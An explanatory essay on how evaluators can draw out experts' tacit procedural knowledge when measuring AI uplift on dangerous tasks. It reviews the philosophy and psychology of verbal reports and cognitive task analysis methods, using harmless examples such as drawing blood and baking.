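# Eliciting experts' tacit procedural knowledge to evaluate AI uplift on dangerous tasks

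## Tacit know-how and the measurement of AI uplift

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. The term is used most often for dangerous tasks. Before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a developer wants to know whether it would enable people to build a weapon or break into a computer network when they otherwise could not. Governments also want to know. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models; laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations; and the risk thresholds that developers have adopted voluntarily.

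The most direct way to measure uplift is a human uplift study, which uses a randomised or similar comparison of people working with and without an AI system. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task with a search engine, and 45 of another 100 finish it with the search engine plus a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer. It is always relative to what the comparison group had. For example, programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a study of the assistants measures what they add to autocomplete.

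Such studies are still few and mostly small. In 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Nobody can ethically run the dangerous task in such a study, and real attackers do not volunteer, so researchers substitute a safer task and recruit students or professionals. They also have to recruit new participants for every new model. Because of these difficulties, although hands-on trials exist, including a 2025 wet-lab trial in which people did physical laboratory work, evaluators also rely on cheaper evidence, mainly written tests and expert judgement.

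Measuring AI uplift on a task depends on knowing what the task demands in practice. Drawing blood from a vein is a harmless example. The written instructions are short: tie the tourniquet, clean the skin, insert the needle, fill the tubes, release the tourniquet, take the needle out. Someone who draws blood for a living also does many things that are not in the instructions. She feels for the bounce of a vein instead of looking for a blue line. She pulls the skin taut so that the vein does not roll away. When the flow stops, she knows whether to wait, shift the needle slightly or try the other arm. This is tacit procedural knowledge, the know-how about carrying out a task, including its order, cues and corrections, that a practitioner uses but does not or cannot readily state.

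An evaluator testing whether a chatbot could help an untrained person draw blood would need tacit know-how at several points. The first is choosing the task, because one built around labelling the tubes is a poor choice if the hard part is finding the vein. (One interviewee recommended asking specialists how good a substitute task is before the study starts.) A good question about stalled blood flow has to come from somebody who has seen it happen. Setting the pass mark requires some idea of how a competent practitioner would score, and somebody has to judge which mistakes end a novice's attempt and which only require a second needle. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, a blog essay on biological risk, argues that AI makes a large difference if the hard part is finding information, and less of one, for now, if the hard part is a physical procedure that depends on feel and years of practice.

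### Knowing how and saying how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of the distinction between know-how and knowledge of facts in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. More maxims about when to use the first ones would not help, since he would have to apply those too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is exercised in doing it and cannot consist in knowing a set of truths about it.

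He thought that a skilled performance follows principles, and that it is always possible in principle to explain why the performer tends to succeed. But explaining is a separate activity with its own standards, and a person who performs well may explain badly. This second point is the important one for anyone who interviews experts, because a phlebotomist who is skilled with the needle may still give a poor account of how she draws blood.

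Philosophers have reopened the question of whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that in this century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the "intellectualists", who hold that it is. They try to stop Ryle's regress by observing that people act on facts without first contemplating them, as when a driver brakes at a red light. They have more trouble with the case of a swimming instructor who points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner believes it, and now knows a fact about how to swim, but would still drown. Many intellectualists answer that the learner does not yet know the fact in the right, practical way. Critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. An evaluator does not need to settle the dispute, because both camps accept that a person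 can have a correct description of how to do something and still be unable to do it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used attention to explain why a willing expert should have trouble finding the words, which Ryle's argument does not explain. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. He argued that a person doing something skilled relies on many particulars in order to attend to something else. We can report what we attend to, but we are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" about the things we merely rely on, and if we turn our whole attention to one of them, it loses the meaning it had in the performance. The phlebotomist attends to the vein and relies on the pressure in her fingertip. If asked about the fingertip, she may guess. The best-known summary of the idea is Polanyi's line in *The Tacit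 Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His argument gives a reason to expect gaps in honest accounts, but it does not show how large they are.

### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists learn from one another to build lasers, thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorted it into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why people fail to state what they know. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson then adapted the scheme to the study of biological weapons programmes. Most writers on AI and biology now use their version, as reported in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014).

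Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but nobody has, whether through inability, unwillingness or impracticality. For example, a baker's recipe may give the baking time but not mention that her oven runs hot. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, calls this kind "relational" and describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or she may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences", and it should worry interviewers most because it happens when both people are doing their best.

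Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill that a person can pass on only if the learner practises it. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. In the laboratory, it might be the steady use of a pipette, a hand tool for moving small volumes of liquid.

Communal tacit knowledge, in Revill and Jefferson's usage, belongs to a group. It develops when experts from different disciplines work together, and it exceeds what each of them knows separately. A surgical team that has worked together for years may handle a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure smoothly, though neither the surgeon nor the anaesthetist could write out everything the team does. Collins's "collective" tacit knowledge is broader and includes whatever a person picks up from living in a society, such as the rules of a language or how to ride a bicycle through traffic.

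Collins holds that people could in principle make both relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and that only collective knowledge resists this, as far as anyone can foresee, so these kinds do not form a scale from sayable to unsayable. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright even if the cyclist cannot, but the equations will not teach a child to ride. Revill and Jefferson's definition concerns this second point, because it depends on whether the learner can do without practice. There are therefore four separate questions about any piece of tacit know-how: whether anyone has written it down, whether the expert could state it if asked the right question, whether an observer could state it where the expert cannot, and whether the written statement would let a novice do the task.

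Much disagreement about AI and tacit knowledge comes from conflating these kinds. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, objected to a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention because its drafters wrote of web-based technologies "facilitating the transfer of tacit knowledge". The drafters had a point about weak tacit knowledge, since people can write down unwritten tricks and post them online, but not about somatic tacit knowledge. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, made a similar distinction for chatbots. He expected AI laboratory assistants to be able to lower the weak and communal barriers, by giving tailored instructions and drawing on many disciplines at once, but to do little about the need for muscle memory. His forecast remains a useful hypothesis for a trial to test.

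The kinds of tacit knowledge are hard to distinguish in practice. Collins observes that they mostly occur together and feel the same to the learner, who needs contact with someone who already knows in every case. A novice whose attempt fails cannot tell whether he lacked a piece of advice or a manual skill. It is therefore better for an evaluator to classify the parts of a task separately than to classify the task as a whole.

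The labels also don't show how long a skill takes to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak instead rank laboratory skills by how hard they are to acquire. They estimate from experience that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. If these estimates are roughly right, a somatic skill may be among the quickest to learn, and an expert's report that something "can't be taught from a book" doesn't show that it would hold a determined novice back for long. Researchers disagree about how far tacit knowledge prevents misuse. Jia and colleagues consider lab inexperience a weak safeguard, while *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that threat assessments underrate tacit knowledge.

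### From practice to prediction

When an evaluator relies on experts to estimate uplift, the reasoning runs through four stages:

1. Practice: what skilled people do when they carry out the task.
2. The account: what an expert reports about it.
3. The test or judgement: questions, pass marks or opinions that somebody builds on the account.
4. The prediction: what a person with AI will achieve.

Each step from one stage to the next can introduce error. When an expert describes her practice, she may leave things out (omission) or add things (invention), such as a rule from her training that she stopped following years ago or a plausible reason for a choice she made by feel. The evaluator then misses real obstacles that the expert omitted and includes invented ones that no novice would meet.

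A hypothetical example shows how much omitted steps can distort an estimate of uplift. A procedure has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. The expert names seven steps and omits three. Novices succeed 90% of the time at each named step and 50% of the time at each omitted one. An evaluator relying on the expert's account would expect about 48% of novices to finish (0.9^7), but only about 6% do (0.9^7 × 0.5^3). If an AI system raises success at each named step to 99%, the evaluator would predict an uplift of about 45 percentage points. The true uplift is under 6 points, because the omitted steps still stop most novices. If the system can also supply the three missing tricks, perhaps from an old forum post, and raises success at each of those steps to 90%, about 68% of novices finish and the true uplift is about 62 points. The same omission can therefore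 lead the evaluator to overestimate or underestimate uplift, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the account alone.

Examiners who turn an expert's account into a test may weight the steps wrongly, because even a complete list does not show which steps decide the outcome. They may give equal marks to a trivial detail and to the step at which most beginners fail, or write most of their questions about whatever is easiest to ask about. Experts can unintentionally mislead them, since what a specialist finds interesting or difficult may not be what stops a beginner. Jia and colleagues make the related point that some expert judgement may take years to acquire and yet be unnecessary for the outcome in question.

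The last step, from test to prediction, can go wrong because the people who supplied the account or sat the test may differ from the people the prediction is about. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The gap is wider in security research, because students and professionals have different motives and constraints from attackers. People also differ in their skill with AI. Another interviewee expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use one.

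### Three meanings of "elicitation"

Specialists use the word "elicitation" for three activities that enter this chain at different places. Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what a human expert knows through interviews, observation or recorded performance, and it produces the account. Probability elicitation means getting experts to put numbers on their beliefs, such as the share of novices who would complete a task with a given model. It produces a forecast, and an expert who describes her work well may still forecast poorly. Capability elicitation means getting an AI model, or a person using it, to show the best performance the model can give.

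Sandbrink meant the last of these when he wrote that evaluations before release need to involve "scaffolding, tooling, and finetuning". Scaffolding is software around the model that organises its work, tooling gives it access to other programs, and fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose. Evaluators who skip these steps may measure low uplift because they used the model poorly. A complaint about "poor elicitation" in an uplift study could refer to a shallow interview, a badly posed forecasting question or an underused model, and each needs a different remedy.

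### Three kinds of validity

Paskov and colleagues use three older research terms for judging whether a study supports the conclusion people draw from it. Construct validity is how well the things a study uses and measures match the ideas they stand for, such as whether a test of "ability to draw blood" measures that ability. Internal validity is how far the study meets the assumptions needed to attribute a difference between groups to the AI system. External validity is how well a sound result carries over to other people, settings and outcomes.

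Omission, invention and wrong weighting all damage construct validity. Randomisation does not fix this, because even a perfectly run trial measures the wrong thing if the task is wrong. The choice of task also limits what a null result can show. As one interviewee stressed, finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Internal validity suffers when members of a search-only group secretly use a chatbot, which is far easier than it is for a control group in a drug trial to get the drug. Studying the wrong population threatens external validity, and so does the passage of time. A trial can estimate how well its participants perform with one model today, but a regulator may need to know how well people will perform with that model after several years of practice. The same interviewee complained that these two questions are often conflated.

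## Laboratory experiments on what skilled people can report

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether an expert's account of her work leaves things out or adds things, because usually nobody has an independent record of what she did and why. Psychologists avoid this problem by using small tasks in which they can measure performance, and often control its causes, and comparing the measurements with what people say.

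### How practice takes steps out of speech

The usual explanation of why practised steps are hard to report comes from the psychologist John Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), which divides the learning of a skill into two stages. In the declarative stage, the learner works out what to do from facts about the task. She makes many mistakes and often talks herself through the steps, and holding the facts in mind leaves her little attention to spare. In the procedural stage, her knowledge is part of the procedure itself. Anderson modelled procedures as sets of "productions", rules of the form "in this situation, do that".

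Anderson called the passage from one stage to the other knowledge compilation, which he attributed to two processes. Composition collapses a sequence of productions into one. Proceduralisation builds the relevant facts into the production, so the person no longer has to recall them. A trainee phlebotomist may have separate rules for anchoring the vein, angling the needle and inserting it, and have to recall something her instructor said to apply each one. After a few hundred patients, composition has merged the rules into one movement that starts when her fingertip finds the vein, and because of proceduralisation she no longer has to recall that a vein rolls under loose skin. If someone asks what she does after finding the vein, she may sincerely answer "I go in" and leave out the anchoring and the angle.

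If Anderson is right, experts should be least likely to mention the steps that come up every time, in the same order and with the same result, because practice has the most opportunity to merge them. They should mention goals, outcomes and departures from routine, since they still have to attend to them. This is a problem for an evaluator because a step that has become routine for the expert may be one that a beginner gets wrong.

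Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, compared the change that comes with practice to compiling a computer program. The process typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available to report. They concluded that a novice may be able to describe things an expert cannot. This suggests interviewing people who learned the job last year as well as people who have done it for twenty years.

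### Typists, golfers and factory managers

Typing is a good test of these ideas because anyone can check a typist's answers against a keyboard. In *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard* (2013), Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues tested whether skilled typists know where the keys are. The typists averaged 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but could correctly label only about 15 letters (57%) on a blank keyboard. When the experimenters asked about one key position at a time, accuracy rose to 79%. These scores are only roughly comparable with typing accuracy, because naming a key is a different task from hitting it, but the typists seem to have been able to report a good part of what they had missed once the questions were specific.

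Doing the task also helps people report what they know. In *Do you know where your fingers have been* (2010), typists judged the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard made larger errors and took longer than those who could look at it or who typed the two letters first. An interviewer should therefore expect a better account from a phlebotomist with a practice arm in front of her than from the same phlebotomist without one.

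The typing work also seems to conflict with Anderson's account. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that novice typists do not appear to ever learn the key locations. If so, people acquire some know-how without first learning it as facts they can state, and recent learners cannot describe it to an interviewer either.

Interviewers often want to know what happened on a particular occasion, rather than a fixed fact such as a keyboard layout. In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance*, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked experienced golfers and novices to describe how to putt in general and to recall a putt they had just made. The experienced golfers gave fuller general descriptions than the novices but remembered less of the particular putt. Beilock and Carr took this as evidence that skilled golfers putt without attending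 to each step. It is also a reason to be cautious about fluent experts, because a golfer who can say a great deal about putting may be repeating what coaches have told her rather than describing what she does.

Some psychologists doubt that skilled golfers putt without thinking. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson used golfers' spoken thoughts to investigate whether advanced skill is automatic or relies on more cognitive involvement. Poor memory of a putt does not settle the question, because the golfer may have attended to the stroke and then forgotten it.

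Describing a skill can also disrupt it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Michael Anderson had golfers of low and intermediate skill learn an unusual putting task. Some then described their actions in detail, while others did an irrelevant verbal task. When they putted again, the more skilled golfers who had described their actions found it harder to regain their earlier standard than those who had done the verbal task. Anyone who wants to record normal skilled performance should probably do so before the detailed interview.

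Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied skills with little manual content. In their best-known task, the participant manages a simulated sugar factory and tries to hold output at a target by changing the number of workers. The computer calculates each month's output from the rule

output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a small random error,

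with output in thousands of tons and workforce in hundreds. Ignoring the error, 900 workers produce 9,000 tons if last month's output was 9,000, but 12,000 tons if it was 6,000. People can learn to steer this factory without discovering the rule.

In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent compared how well participants controlled such systems with how well they answered a written questionnaire afterwards. Practice improved control but had no effect on the answers. Verbal instruction improved the answers, but it improved control only when participants also had to talk while they worked. Talking without instruction improved neither. The result for instruction alone is a concern for anyone who uses a written test to estimate uplift, because the test would have shown a benefit that did not appear in performance.

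They also found that people who controlled the system better sometimes answered worse. Some psychologists have read this as a sign of two antagonistic ways of learning, but it could also arise because good managers get the factory to its target and keep it there. They therefore see fewer of its other states than bad managers do, and have less experience to draw on when a questionnaire asks how the factory moves from state to state. In later experiments, as this explanation predicts, better controllers had explored fewer changes of state, and people who had explored more answered more questions. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that skill displaces reportable knowledge. But it does suggest asking people who have failed often what failure looks like, because skilled performers may not have seen much of it.

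The gap between how well people control a system and how well they answer questions about it also depends on the task. In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that a crucial factor was how salient the relationship was between a decision and the system's response. A phlebotomist sees at once whether blood flows, and can probably connect that with what her hand just did. When she describes her technique, she is more likely to leave out a cause whose effect arrives late or alongside several other effects.

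### Giving the wrong reasons

The problems described so far mostly involve missing knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people also give explanations that have little to do with what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

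In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

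In the most informative experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each detail had influenced their ratings. Their reports matched the true effects closely for intelligence (a correlation of .94), but not for sympathy (.14), flexibility (.11) or liking (−.31).

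A separate group, who never saw the file, answered questions about how such details would affect their judgement. Their answers were as accurate as the readers' on intelligence (.98) and as poor on the other three ratings. The two groups' answers correlated closely on all four ratings (.77 to .99). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had applied the same common-sense theory as the other group, without looking inward at all, and that this theory happened to be right about intelligence.

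Evaluators could borrow this comparison with outsiders. If a nurse who has read the manual but never drawn blood gives the same explanations as the phlebotomist, the explanations may still be correct, but the interviewer has not recovered any tacit knowledge. The most interesting parts of the expert's account are those that differ from the outsider's and turn out to be right.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of a judgement accurately when that cause is noticeable and plausible, and when their training gives them explicit rules. They thought a car mechanic would be reasonably accurate about how he decides between an ignition fault and a carburettor fault, because he remembers the rules he learned. They expected people to be especially likely to overlook the influence of context and of things that don't happen. A phlebotomist who relies on feeling no resistance at the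 needle tip, for example, would probably fail to report that cue.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other influences may have mattered more than the one they manipulated. Their studies did not rule out the possibility that people could report accurately in some conditions, for instance if they were coached to watch their own thinking and then interrupted mid-task.

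*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the original review of earlier research selective. It also argued that the data from the original experiments were undermined by "demand characteristics", the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment criticized the statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. The general claim about introspection is therefore in dispute, but the narrower claim that people readily give plausible reasons that are wrong seems much safer.

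### The case for verbal reports

Ericsson and Simon blamed much of the bad record on bad questions. They treated speech as behaviour that itself needs explaining, as an instrument reading does. In their model, people can report the few items they are currently attending to, which are held in short-term memory, and whichever of those they can later retrieve from long-term memory. If asked about anything else, they have to guess.

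Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation by how much work the speaker has to do to answer. At Level 1, the words are already in her mind, as when someone multiplying 17 by 45 says "315" on reaching that intermediate result. At Level 2, she has to put something non-verbal, such as an image, into words, which may slow her down but should leave her train of thought largely unchanged. At Level 3, she has to filter or explain her thoughts. This may require information she would not otherwise have attended to, so it can change how she does the task.

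Karpf had 40 people think aloud and 20 work in silence while they learned to discriminate between pairs of letters. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those thinking aloud took about 50% longer. By contrast, Gagné and Smith found that having to explain each move improved people's performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. People who gave a reason for every move solved it in fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards.

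Under the model, a trustworthy report has to meet fairly strict conditions. The person should speak during the task, or immediately after it while some of the content is still in short-term memory. She should talk about this occasion, not her usual method. The request should be open, because a "yes" to "Did you feel for the bounce of the vein?" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of the bounce. Questions about motives, general procedures or imaginary situations invite her to theorise, perhaps without noticing.

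Even a report that meets all these conditions will have gaps. Ericsson and Simon expected people to report little about recognition, movement and heavily practised steps beyond their results. People who could solve a mechanical puzzle repeatedly gave only a sketchy account of how they did it. People also go quiet when a task becomes difficult, so when the phlebotomist is silent, they may have either nothing to attend to at that moment or too much.

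In one experiment they describe, Wilson (1974) had people learn to sort items into categories and write down the rules they were using. A week later, the same people sorted the items again from their own written rules. Their new sorting was closer to that of strangers who had only the written rules than to their own original sorting. They had evidently known something during the experiment that they left out of the rules. All the sortings were similar, however, so the omissions made little difference.

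Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later tested whether thinking aloud alters performance. Their meta-analysis pooled 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. The average effect of thinking aloud was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts and actions improved performance, and every kind of verbal reporting tended to lengthen the task. Ericsson had helped develop the theory they were testing. Although the average effect was near zero, some studies have found that talking hinders people on tasks such as recognising faces or solving puzzles that require a sudden insight.

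The meta-analysis is good evidence that an interviewer can usually ask an expert to think aloud without harming her performance, provided speed does not matter. It does not show whether she mentions everything a beginner would need, because she could perform as usual while leaving half the steps out of her account.

### How far the two sides conflict

Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson more than their papers' titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon cite Nisbett and Wilson's results with approval when they warn against asking people for their motives. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. They deny only that knowing this content gives people access to the process that produced it. Their positions on what a phlebotomist could report are roughly as follows.

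| What she reports | Nisbett and Wilson | Ericsson and Simon |
|---|---|---|
| What she is attending to as she works | Accept it, but not as an explanation | Trust it, and expect gaps |
| What she noticed during the draw she has just finished | Accept more readily than a later report | Trust it if she speaks at once |
| Why she chose that arm | Doubt it, unless her training supplies the rule | Doubt it, unless she had the reason in mind at the time |
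| How she usually draws blood | Expect common theories and remembered rules | Doubt that it reflects particular draws |
| What she would do with a different patient | Doubt it | Doubt it |

Ericsson and Simon disagree with Nisbett and Wilson about what a correct explanation proves. Both pairs discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and the person typically saw within 45 seconds that a weight would turn it into a pendulum. Fewer than a third later reported using the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in several steps did mention it, as one would expect if reports depend on what people attended to. Nisbett and Wilson point to the people who had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint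 that helped no one. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

On this evidence, I would ask experts to think aloud as they work, as Ericsson and Simon recommend, and treat the reasons they give as hypotheses, in line with Nisbett and Wilson. The phlebotomist's running commentary is the best available record of what she attends to. Researchers can test her reasons by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether her performance changes.

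### From minutes to days

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but many of the procedures that evaluators care about take days. As a harmless example, a sourdough baker spends two days feeding a starter, mixing the dough, shaping it and baking it, with waits in between. She could think aloud while shaping the loaf but hardly for the whole two days, so an interviewer would have to rely on her memory for much of the rest. Even in laboratory tasks, one test of reports given afterwards found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task. A baker who has made hundreds of similar loaves could also easily confuse one with another.

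On the other hand, long procedures contain slow decisions. The baker looks at the dough, wonders whether it has risen enough and decides to give it another hour. Ericsson and Simon's model implies that she can report such deliberation, at least soon afterwards, though she may not be able to say much about how she moves her hands. Experiments on typing and putting may therefore exaggerate how much of a long procedure experts can't describe.

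These experiments probably understate the problem of wrong explanations. Nisbett and Wilson knew what had influenced their participants because they had manipulated it. A baker whose loaf comes out dense can't easily tell whether the cause was the flour, the starter or a cold kitchen the day before. She gets only one ambiguous result every two days, so she could believe a wrong explanation for years. Several people may also share the work of a long procedure, and an experiment on one typist or golfer cannot show what a team knows collectively.

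The percentages do not transfer to real procedures either. When a typist cannot place 11 of the 26 letters, a beginner loses almost nothing, because the letters are printed on the keys. But an expert who omits one step in twenty may omit one that every beginner needs to succeed. Studies that score surgeons' accounts against fuller lists of steps come closer to real procedures.

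## Interview and protocol methods, step by step

Researchers build those fuller lists with cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of structured methods for identifying the steps, cues and decisions behind skilled performance. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams*, by Pfandler, Stefan and colleagues, reports more than 100 variants, but most of them combine a few basic procedures.

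The procedures differ mainly in what the expert draws on when she answers. She may describe the task from memory, retell one occasion, talk through an invented problem, or do the job while somebody records it. The evidence on verbal reports favours recording the job, but this is the hardest to arrange, so most projects start by asking for a description from memory.

### Laying out the task

John Annett and his colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. The analyst begins with the goal of the task rather than a list of actions, because people doing a complex job may reach the same goal by different routes (Annett, 2003, *Hierarchical Task Analysis*). For a blood draw, the goal might be "usable, labelled tubes and an unharmed patient". The analyst breaks this into subgoals, such as finding a vein, entering it and filling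 the tubes, and breaks those into smaller ones.

Annett calls each unit an operation. The analyst records its goal, the circumstances that call for it, the action, and the feedback by which the worker knows she has reached the goal. A "plan" gives the order of operations. It can be a fixed sequence, a choice between actions depending on circumstances, or a set of operations that the worker must carry out at the same time.

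Almost any action can be divided further, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Annett's rule is to multiply the probability of failure at an operation by the severity of that failure, and stop when the product is acceptable. In practice, both numbers are often estimates. The probability also depends on who is doing the task, and Annett notes that a training programme for complete novices may need much more detail than a redesign of equipment for experienced operators. An evaluator who wants to know what would stop a novice therefore has to divide the task more finely than a hospital writing instructions for its own staff.

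Hierarchical task analysis organises knowledge that must come from other sources, such as observation, manuals, accident records or interviews. A cue that nobody mentions, such as the bounce of a vein, will not be in the diagram. But a blank entry under "feedback" shows the analyst what to ask next. *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a study of how doctors place a breathing tube, used the method in this way, arranging its interview questions by subtask. One question was what the doctor sees or feels that confirms the blade's position.

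### The interview used in surgical training

Surgical educators usually interview experts one at a time. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons about making an emergency airway through the front of the neck. Each surgeon described the goal, the equipment, the major steps, and when and when not to perform the procedure. They also described the actions and decisions within the steps, the conditions for choosing each alternative, and the standards for a good result.

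Getting an outline of the major steps before the detail helps the interviewer see when an expert's detailed account skips part of it. In a study of an operation in which a surgeon injects bone cement into a fractured vertebra, Pfandler and colleagues followed the outline by asking experts the same questions about every sub-step, including what they decide, on what basis, what they attend to and what feedback they get. Surgeons judged when the cement was ready by the time since mixing and by whether it felt like chewing gum when probed. Nurses looked for it to "curl" instead of falling. An interviewer who had talked only to surgeons would have missed the nurses' sign, which a beginner might find easier to use.

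Questions about errors come last. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* includes prompts about errors the expert has made or seen, about examples of good and bad performance, and about the step that matters most for the patient.

This kind of interview is good at recovering weak tacit knowledge, because the interviewer asks about the task moment by moment. It is less good at recovering steps that practice has merged, because the interviewer can only ask about sub-steps he has heard of. The expert can name a sensation, such as the chewing-gum feel of the cement, but a learner still has to handle cement to learn what the name means.

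### Going over one incident several times

In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues published in the 1980s, the interviewer takes the expert through one real incident several times. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* describes the opening stages. The participants, who had worked on disease outbreaks, each chose a challenging incident that involved other agencies and then recalled it freely.

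*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives forms for a shortened version of the method. The expert tells the story of her most recent problem, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline. On the second pass, she corrects the timeline and adds to it. On the third, the interviewer stops at each entry and asks what information she needed, where she got it, what she did with it and how the case compared with typical ones. The full method normally ends with "what if" questions, such as what a less experienced person might have done at that point.

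Suppose a phlebotomist recalls a frail patient whose vein collapsed. In her first account, she may go straight from inserting the needle to changing arms. In her second, she adds that she tried a smaller tube before changing arms. She doesn't mention that the blood had begun to flow more slowly until the interviewer asks what made her switch tubes.

The critical decision method is well suited to eliciting cues and judgements in difficult cases, but poorly suited to obtaining a complete procedure, because people describing an emergency have no reason to mention the parts that went as usual. *Designing for implementation*, a study of how trauma staff screen patients for partner violence, used the method for critical or atypical cases and applied cognitive task analysis for routine work. In a systematic review, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, 23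 of the 35 studies of expert decision-making in a clinical scenario used the critical decision method. Much health research has a narrower aim than recovering a full procedure, so the method's popularity there is no reason to choose it for recovering a ten-step procedure in order.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

The US Navy wanted a form of CTA that its course designers could use, though they had little time and most had no training in psychology. The result was applied cognitive task analysis, which *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (Militello and Hutton, 1998) presents as a toolkit of three interviews. A technical report, *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997), describes the interviews in more detail.

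The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which ones require cognitive skill. The interviewer avoids detail at this stage to leave the later interviews for the difficult parts.

The second is the knowledge audit. The interviewer works through types of expertise that research has found in many occupations, such as noticing cues that others miss, spotting anomalies, improvising, and seeing how a situation arose and where it is heading. For each type, the interviewer asks for a real example, the cues and strategies the expert used, and why a less experienced person would find it hard. One fireground commander explained that when a crew searches a building without being able to see, they stop, hold their breath and listen for a victim's breathing. A novice may not know what sounds to listen for, and the noise of their own breathing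 apparatus gets in the way.

In the third interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario, which may be only a paper exercise. She picks out the main events, and for each one the interviewer asks how she reads the situation, what she would do, which cues matter and what errors a novice might make. Militello and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the realism of the simulation mattered little. That may be true for a commander's decisions but seems unlikely for manual skill, since typists locate letters much better with a keyboard in front of them.

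Finally, the analyst collects the answers in a cognitive demands table, with a row for each difficult element and columns for why it is difficult, common errors, and cues and strategies. *Development of a Clinical Interface for a Novel Newborn Resuscitation Device* includes such a table for assessing a newborn. One entry under "why is it difficult" is that staff have to judge heart rate, chest movement, muscle tone and skin colour together, and reassess them every 30 seconds.

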